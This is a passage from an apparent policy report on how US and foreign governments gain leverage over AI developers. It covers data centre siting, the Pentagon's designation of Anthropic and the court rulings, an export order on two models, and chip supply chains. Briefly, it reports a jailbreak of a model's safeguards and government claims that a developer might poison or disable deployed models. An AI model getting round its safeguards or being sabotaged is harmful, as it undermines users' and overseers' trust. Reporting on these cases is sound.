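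The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Over a full year, xAI would owe at most about $45 million if the judge treated the plant as a single violation, or about $1.2 billion if she counted 27 turbines separately. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, 495 megawatts could run about $14 billion of computing equipment, which would lose roughly $2.8 billion in value if it sat idle for a year. So even the larger penalty might have been worth paying to start a year earlier. An order to switch off the turbines would be much more serious for xAI, and other developers would see that they can't rely on a friendly regulator's assurances.

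### Why governments still pay to host data centres

While some states pause construction, others offer developers subsidies, mostly sales tax exemptions for computing equipment. At a 6% tax rate, an exemption would save the developer of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus $336 million on $5.6 billion of equipment, and the developer would save again whenever it replaced the chips. Gargano and Giacoletti (2025), cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, find that such subsidies meaningfully affect where companies build.

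Virginia has some of the best evidence on what a state gets in return for a tax exemption. In 2019 its legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. In 2024 they found that the state recovered only about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar of tax it gave up. They also found that a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction but about 50 once it is running.

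Local governments often do much better, because they collect property tax on the buildings and equipment. Loudoun County estimates that its data centres pay about $26 in taxes for every dollar of public services they use. A county can therefore gain from a project on which the state loses money. A town can also lose from a project that benefits a larger area, for example when the noise is confined to the town but the construction jobs are spread across the area.

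Secrecy helps developers keep these subsidies. The sociologist Eric Bonds found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. A county that can't discuss an offer with its neighbours can't easily find out whether they have received a better one, or whether the developer has a second site. Residents may also learn who is behind a project only after officials have negotiated most of the terms.

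States could save money by agreeing not to outbid each other for data centres, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. In April 2026 Maine's governor vetoed a pause on new data centres similar to New York's. WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a copy of New York Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, says she will seek to repeal the state's sales tax exemptions for very large data centres. If she succeeds, nearby states can keep their exemptions and advertise the tax savings.

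### Conditions on AI models

State governors have the strongest hold over a developer's next American site. They can influence both the grid and air permits, and a developer can't avoid that influence by moving to the next county. Most demands from governors and local officials have concerned electricity bills, water and noise. Local officials would struggle to demand more, because they get their zoning powers from the state and may generally use them only to regulate land. A judge would therefore probably strike down a permit condition about what a model may do or who may use it.

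The federal government wants to use the models, but it has little control over most sites. In Southaven, for example, it had a military reason to keep Grok running but couldn't stop a civil rights organisation from suing over the plant's exhaust.

The federal government has more control where it owns the land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites for AI data centres. The leases would have required developers to protect their model weights and help government experts test models for national security risks. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any developer had signed a lease, so it provides no evidence of how much developers would accept in exchange for land.

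The federal government also owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, the main power producer around Memphis, whose board approved 150 megawatts for xAI in 2024. The president appoints that board and could try to use it to make electricity conditional on testing, though the utility's legal duties might prevent this.

Some national governments have fewer such obstacles. British ministers can take a planning decision away from a local council, and have approved data centres that councils had refused, so they could more easily tie a site's approval to a promise about AI. But the British government has been trying to attract data centres, and a developer that disliked the terms could build in another country.

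## Purchasing bans, export orders and release reviews in the United States

The federal government is a large customer of AI developers and controls their exports, though it has little say over where they build data centres. In 2026 it used both its purchasing and its export controls against Anthropic. In March the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned Anthropic's model Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic has not changed its terms in response to the purchasing ban, but it withdrew both models on the day of the export order.

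### A $200 million contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an overview written for Congress. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

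The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed and quotes the two sides' emails. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the Pentagon's AI contracts, so an exception for Anthropic might have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one.

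Anthropic limited Claude's use in autonomous weapons because it thought the model was too unreliable for work where a mistake could kill people. It limited surveillance because it argued that the law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, so even a lawful use might be an abuse. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

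The Pentagon held that the president and his appointees should decide how to fight a war, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule them. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said the armed forces need full access to any model in their sensitive systems (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk to operations even if it never intends sabotage.

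This argument is strongest for urgent operations, when an officer has no time to check a contract or phone a company. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop Anthropic from selling to other customers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

The Pentagon also seems to have accepted similar limits from a competitor, OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The important difference may be who decides whether a use breaks the rules. OpenAI said that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety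 theater" in a memo to his staff.

### The ultimatum and the order of 27 February

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets agencies exclude the supplier's products. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

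Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Taken literally, that last order would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the armed forces and also supply Anthropic with computing power. It could have forced Anthropic to close. But the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the order, and the formal designation on 3 March was much narrower.

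The bargaining formula helps explain why Hegseth threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor instead of only cancelling its contract. Cancellation alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. If replacing Claude would have cost the Pentagon more than that, cancellation gave the Pentagon no bargaining power. The wider threat raised Anthropic's possible loss to billions of dollars.

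Anthropic still refused, partly because, as it told the court, giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set it up. Unlike the law firms that settled with the White House in 2025, it could also afford to wait for a judge, because most of its revenue came from customers who didn't work for the government.

The negotiations continued after the designation. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close", but they never signed a deal.

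### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the difference in the statutes' wording mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
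| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

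On 26 March, Lin suspended the designation under section 3252, Trump's order and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

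In August Lin ruled against the government on most points. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a later version, but Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do the same. She also found that officials had skipped required steps. They were legally required to explain to Congress which milder measures they had considered, but did not do so. Michael wrote the risk assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic, although the rules assign that task to a different under secretary.

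Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising the government in public, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's own memorandum was strong evidence of that motive, because it said the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also found that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy and excluded it only when it refused a contract term. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that section 4713 depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulated the product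 by training Claude to refuse some tasks.

That reasoning doesn't fit the original dispute very well. The two limits were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. But training can restrict what Claude does for a government user. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court relied on such refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them.

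Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, in keeping with the words around it, and warned that the majority's reading lets the government exclude any contractor that enforces terms officials dislike. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company, which could qualify for exclusion because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

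Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The case was still open at the end of November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can still buy it, and the government's central purchasing agency put Anthropic back on its lists after the March injunction.

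### What the ban cost Anthropic

The lost contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's sales. On 12 February the company put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion, and in May the figure passed $47 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, the contract would have provided 0.7% of revenue at the February rate and 0.2% at the May rate.

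Contractors were a larger worry. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement of the government's orders would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

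Anthropic has since said that the blacklisting cost it billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. As Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out, this is the company's own estimate, and no court has set damages.

The surviving ban can still cause Anthropic losses beyond its legal scope. It covers products that a contractor uses "as part of the performance" of a Pentagon contract, and it is unclear whether this includes, for example, a payroll program that runs on Claude. A cautious contractor may find it cheaper to drop Anthropic everywhere than to check every program.

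Some of the publicity helped Anthropic. On 28 February, the day after the order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, while some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. The timing suggests that the dispute caused much of Claude's rise. But a ranking doesn't show how many people kept using Claude or paid for it, and consumer subscriptions bring Anthropic much less revenue than business customers do.

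The rise in Anthropic's revenue between February and May does not show that the dispute caused it or that the ban did no harm. Demand for AI was growing quickly, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the ban. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had hurt the company's reputation much, because investors had since valued it at more than $900 billion. In response to a similar argument, Lin said that the company had done well while her injunction was protecting it from most of the government's measures.

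Anthropic's share price is just as hard to interpret. The shares began trading on 19 November. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, and the shares were trading at around $87, down from $97.17 at the previous day's close (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). However, they had already fallen from an opening price of $111.50 before he spoke.

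### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

The Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude immediately. In his order, Trump allowed six months for the change and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help. American forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Michael admitted in May that the Pentagon had relied on one company's AI ("single-threaded on one vendor") and that fitting a new model into classified systems took far more work than installing ordinary software (Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

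Anthropic made little use of this dependence. It had promised a smooth handover, and it had no way to shut down models already in use. Threatening to abandon troops during a war would also have confirmed the Pentagon's argument.

The government soon needed Anthropic more for cybersecurity as well. In April the company gave selected partners its new model Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. News reports said the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, began using it. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Michael explained the apparent contradiction by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

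By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems. In the bargaining formula, this reduces what the Pentagon would lose in its next dispute with any one of them. The ban failed to remove Anthropic's two limits, but it gave the department a strong reason to end its dependence on one company and showed the new suppliers what they might lose by refusing its demands.

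### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two more powerful models. It provided Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in collaboration with the government, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter forbidding the company to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

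Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export control on one named company. An export control bars sending goods, software or technology abroad without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

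Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model stays on a server. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), an analysis by a former legal adviser to the State Department, also treats the order as unprecedented.

The order affected Americans because export law defines a foreign person by citizenship and immigration status, not location. Someone living in Ohio on a student visa counts as foreign. The order also covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could have blocked users by country, but it didn't know every user's citizenship or immigration status, and it said it could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice. It therefore disabled both models for all customers late on 12 June.

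Anthropic believed the cause was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found one. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic was describing its own product, and the government published no evidence for or against its account.

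Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and the company said it could supply the model to American organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The order ended after eighteen days, on 30 June, when Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

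### Why the export order was more powerful

The purchasing ban lost Anthropic one customer and frightened some others, but the export order made it withdraw two models from all customers. The Pentagon contract was worth $200 million over two years, or about $274,000 a day. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If the two new models would have brought in only 1% of that, withdrawing them cost nearly five times as much per day as losing the contract. Their true share isn't public, and customers could still use older versions of Claude, which reduced the loss.

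Anthropic could still sell to banks and software firms after the Pentagon stopped buying from it, but only the Commerce Department could grant the export licence it needed. Meanwhile, customers who needed the best available model could turn to a competitor that had not received a letter like the one Anthropic received.

Challenging the order in court would also have been harder. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. That law had given Anthropic some of its best arguments against the Pentagon. The company could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the 2018 Act. But even a fast case might have taken weeks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so talking to officials was probably quicker and safer.

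The order had few drawbacks for the government at first, but they would have grown with time. American hospitals and power companies had lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers did. Lutnick's first exemption, for the organisations that defend critical infrastructure, dealt with that problem before Fable 5 went back on sale. A ban of several months would also have upset millions of American users and helped foreign developers. An export order is therefore most useful when it is brief and comes just after a release, when the developer has the most to lose and the country does not yet rely on the model.

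### Voluntary reviews and the September accord

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the export order. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models with the industry. The NSA runs the testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. A developer may legally decline, but declining has been riskier since June, when developers learned that Commerce can halt a release with one letter.

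Another developer soon gave the government more than the executive order required. On 26 June it announced that it had shown its next models to officials before launch. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. Officials influenced who got early access without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court.

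However, cooperation doesn't guarantee protection. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview in April and released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government, but it still received Lutnick's letter. If developers come to think that officials will act against them anyway, they have less reason to cooperate voluntarily.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. In October he named Jay Clayton to head the Super Intelligence Force, which works with the Justice Department's task force. A presidential body can coordinate agencies, but binding orders to companies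 require a power that Congress has granted, such as control of exports.

| Measure | Who must obey | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under section 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors, in Pentagon work | A contractor can lose its contract |
| Export order, 12–30 June 2026 | Anthropic | Civil or criminal penalties |
| Reviews under Executive Order 14409 | Nobody outside the government | No legal penalty, but Commerce could issue an export order |
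| Accord of 29 September | Nobody | Embarrassment and worse relations with the White House |

A promise in the accord could still become partly enforceable. If a company falsely told investors that an independent auditor had approved its controls, shareholders and the securities regulator could act over that statement under existing law. But a company that openly abandoned its promise would probably face only criticism.

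The states have gone further than the federal government in some respects. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, a suit the company called unfair. OpenAI has said it supports federal testing of advanced models, which could give developers one federal process instead of several state ones.

### Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

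The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, goes further than a purchasing ban. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before its other orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

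Presidents have mainly used their powers under the Defense Production Act to change the order in which companies serve their customers. In January 2001 the government required gas suppliers to keep serving a nearly bankrupt Californian utility. In March 2020 Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which it was already preparing to do. In 2023 Biden issued an order under a different part of the Act that required AI developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

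The government would have a reasonable case for using the Act to obtain Claude without the two limits. Anthropic already makes the product, and because the limits existed only in the contract, removing them would take no engineering. Anthropic could reply that the regulations normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't sell the item. But the Commerce Department, which wrote those regulations, can direct a company to accept such an order anyway. A court might still doubt that Congress meant the government to use a law about priorities to change a product's conditions of use.

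Forcing Anthropic to train a new model without its usual refusals would be a much bigger step. The government would be asking for something the company doesn't sell. Anthropic would probably also argue that a model's answers reflect the company's editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects.

The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the president can't compel engineers to build a model that Anthropic has been ordered to deliver. A company under such an order could obey slowly, and officials would struggle to prove that a disappointing model resulted from reluctance. These limits matter less for an existing model, which the company only has to hand over.

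### What nationalisation would obtain

An American president who distrusted a developer's cooperation couldn't take over the company on his own authority. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition some property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

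Congress could pass a new law authorising the government to take over an AI developer. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law that let the president take over transport in wartime, and the government ran them until 1920. The Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners fairly. Buying all of Anthropic at the price of its November share sale would cost around $1.5 trillion, more than a fifth of annual federal spending.

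A partial stake would be cheaper. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for grants that Congress had mostly already funded. The government could buy Anthropic shares on the stock market without a new seizure power. But the founders' special share carries a majority of the votes, so even an enormous purchase of ordinary shares wouldn't give officials control.

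The railways kept most of their value under government control because the tracks and engines stayed in place, but an AI developer's value depends much more on people who can leave. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California law voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers who objected to a takeover could start work at another company within days.

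AI staff have used this power against their own employers. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within five days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Military work is still a sensitive subject for staff, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in its case against the Pentagon.

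A government that seized the model weights would have a working model even if the staff left. According to the evidence in Lin's case, a deployed version of Claude doesn't degrade on its own, but improving it means training a replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth $10 billion to the government in its first year, and that this value halves every year as competitors improve. The seized model would be worth about $19 billion over five years. If the staff stayed and kept it up to date, it would be worth $10 billion every year, or $50 billion in total. The government would lose about 60% of the value it had hoped to gain, and a competitor that hired the staff might gain some of it.

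In a serious war, many researchers might willingly stay after a government takeover, as physicists joined the Manhattan Project. High pay would persuade others. The government could also pressure foreign staff through their visas, though this might drive the best of them to other countries. A takeover would therefore work best when the staff already agreed with its purpose, but then the government could probably get much of what it wanted with an ordinary contract.

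## Moving abroad and access to foreign markets

A developer that feared another export order or a government takeover could try to move to a friendlier country. Copying a one-terabyte file of model weights to a foreign server takes about 13 minutes on a fast connection, but building a data centre to run the model takes about two years, and longer in many countries.

### What can leave

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates how long a big company takes to get from project approval to running chips in each of ten countries. The estimates leave out the earlier work of finding land and getting planning permission. The other times in this table are rough.

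| What would move | Time needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Minutes or hours | An export order |
| Legal seat | Months | Shareholders' consent and US tax law |
| Staff | Months | Visas, and people who don't want to go |
| Chips | Weeks or months | Export licences and a shortage of sites with spare power |
| A new data centre | 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 42 in Germany | Permits, grid connections, equipment |
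| Existing buildings, substations and power contracts | Cannot move | |

A developer gains little by moving only its legal seat abroad. If the old shareholders keep at least 80% of the company, American tax law usually still treats it as American. Its American staff owe US tax wherever they live, and some export rules restrict the work they can do abroad. To keep selling to American businesses, the developer would also have to keep obeying American courts and regulators.

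A developer is therefore much more likely to put its next data centre abroad than to relocate the whole company. The Persian Gulf is the main test of how much independence from its home government a developer gains by doing so.

### What the UAE offers and receives

Stargate UAE, the planned one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus that the Emirati company G42 is building. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the campus will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. The UAE's main attraction is speed, because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

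The UAE is also an investor and a customer. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX joined OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. On 2 November 2026, the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan production and sales, as UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. A developer that fell out with the Emirati government could lose a site, a shareholder and a large contract at once.

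In return, the UAE gets advanced chips. Unnamed sources told Reuters that a draft deal would give G42 100,000 of them a year, a fifth of the total, with American companies getting the rest (Malay Mail, 2025). Besides cutting AI ties with China, the UAE had to promise to finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It also agreed to reserve the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and to tighten checks on their customers.

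Accounts of the campus's progress differ. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026 and that 500 megawatts of the campus will start up this year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported in October that the first 200 megawatts were nearly finished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November, listed no working capacity but projected 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028, at a total cost of $37.9 billion. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so these dates are uncertain.

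Epoch AI thinks G42, an Emirati company, will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, this reverses Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which a foreign investor loses bargaining power to the host state once it has sunk money into the country. In the UAE, the host's own company is sinking money into buildings that are worth little without American chips and an American tenant. Chips also need replacing every few years, so the UAE will have to keep asking the US government for more.

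### Licences that follow the chips

Until July 2026 even Microsoft and OpenAI needed US licences to send advanced chips to the UAE, and approval could take months. The text of a new rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement but exempts three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies
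- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

After April, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their exemption unless they have become American companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means, which gives Commerce officials a great deal of discretion. Anthropic isn't on the list of exempt companies, so it has no exemption for chips of its own. It could ask Commerce to add it to the list, or presumably rent computing power in the UAE from Amazon or Google.

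The UAE earned this treatment partly by fighting Iran. It carried out dozens of airstrikes, and its officials then lobbied the White House for easier access to chips, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Critics suspect another reason, an investment in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, was among the investors who agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the company, and President Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's access to chips in Abu Dhabi depended on a negotiation between two governments about much more than AI.

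American regulations still require a licence for the most advanced chips everywhere in the world, but most allied countries can now import them without one because the US Commerce Department's guidance is not to enforce the requirement there. A developer that moved to France could lose its supply if officials changed that guidance, which would not require a new law.

Moving to China would be worse. Wise explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* that the licence requirement applies to any company headquartered in Macau or in a country on the US "D:5" list, wherever its other offices are. The list covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A developer headquartered in Shanghai would need a licence for chips at a data centre in Spain.

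### The narrow points of the supply chain

The United States can control chips made abroad because their makers rely on American design software and machinery. Under its foreign direct product rules, it can require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a third country. Other governments control steps in chip production that the United States can't easily replace.

Akimitsu compares these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A single supplier with the whole market scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Frontier models score only about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while the steps further back score much higher.

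| Step | Score | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | South Korea, the United States |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | About 9,800 | China |
| Lithography for the most advanced chips | 10,000 | The Netherlands |

Some governments have used this control. Since 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, has refused to let the manufacturer ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

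A government with a high score can't necessarily pressure a particular developer. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports to Taiwan, the machines already there would keep working for some time, and the eventual chip shortage would affect every buyer. ASML would also lose its biggest customers. Taiwan could cause a shortage much faster, but its economy depends on selling chips and its defence depends on American support.

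China's control over gallium may weaken with time. Akimitsu notes that gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could build refineries. That would take years, and a government facing a sudden embargo would have only its stockpile to rely on in the meantime.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

A developer would not escape the reach of states by moving its data centres offshore. Coastal countries have authority over fixed installations up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and a ship beyond that is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. Microsoft put a container of servers on the seabed off Scotland in 2018 and raised it two years later, but has since ended the project. Chinese companies operate a few small underwater data centres near the coast.

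Computing in orbit is still experimental. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip, while Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to match the computing power of about 253,000 H100s. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. Developers would gain little independence from states by moving to orbit, because they would still need such permission. The Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for authorising and supervising its companies' activities in space.

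### What hosts lose by competing

If several countries want the same data centre, none can demand concessions worth much more than its own site's advantage over the next best one. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life, and an Emirati one is worth 3.5% more. On these figures, if the United States asked for nothing, the UAE could demand concessions worth roughly $350 million before the developer did better in America.

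War can erase that advantage. In one scenario, the conflict with Iran delays an Emirati project by six months and raises its building and insurance costs. The project is then worth 1.7% less than the American site, so the UAE would have to offer about $170 million to compete. In a longer war, the gap would be 7.8%. The model leaves out differences in revenue between countries and relies on many debatable assumptions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

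If the UAE and the United States agreed to impose the same conditions, a developer could still go elsewhere. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American project about $550 million and makes it less attractive than one in Finland, Canada or India. Without the delay, each of these countries must therefore be within about $550 million of the United States. An agreement that left them out could not raise the price of an American site by much more than that without making them more attractive.

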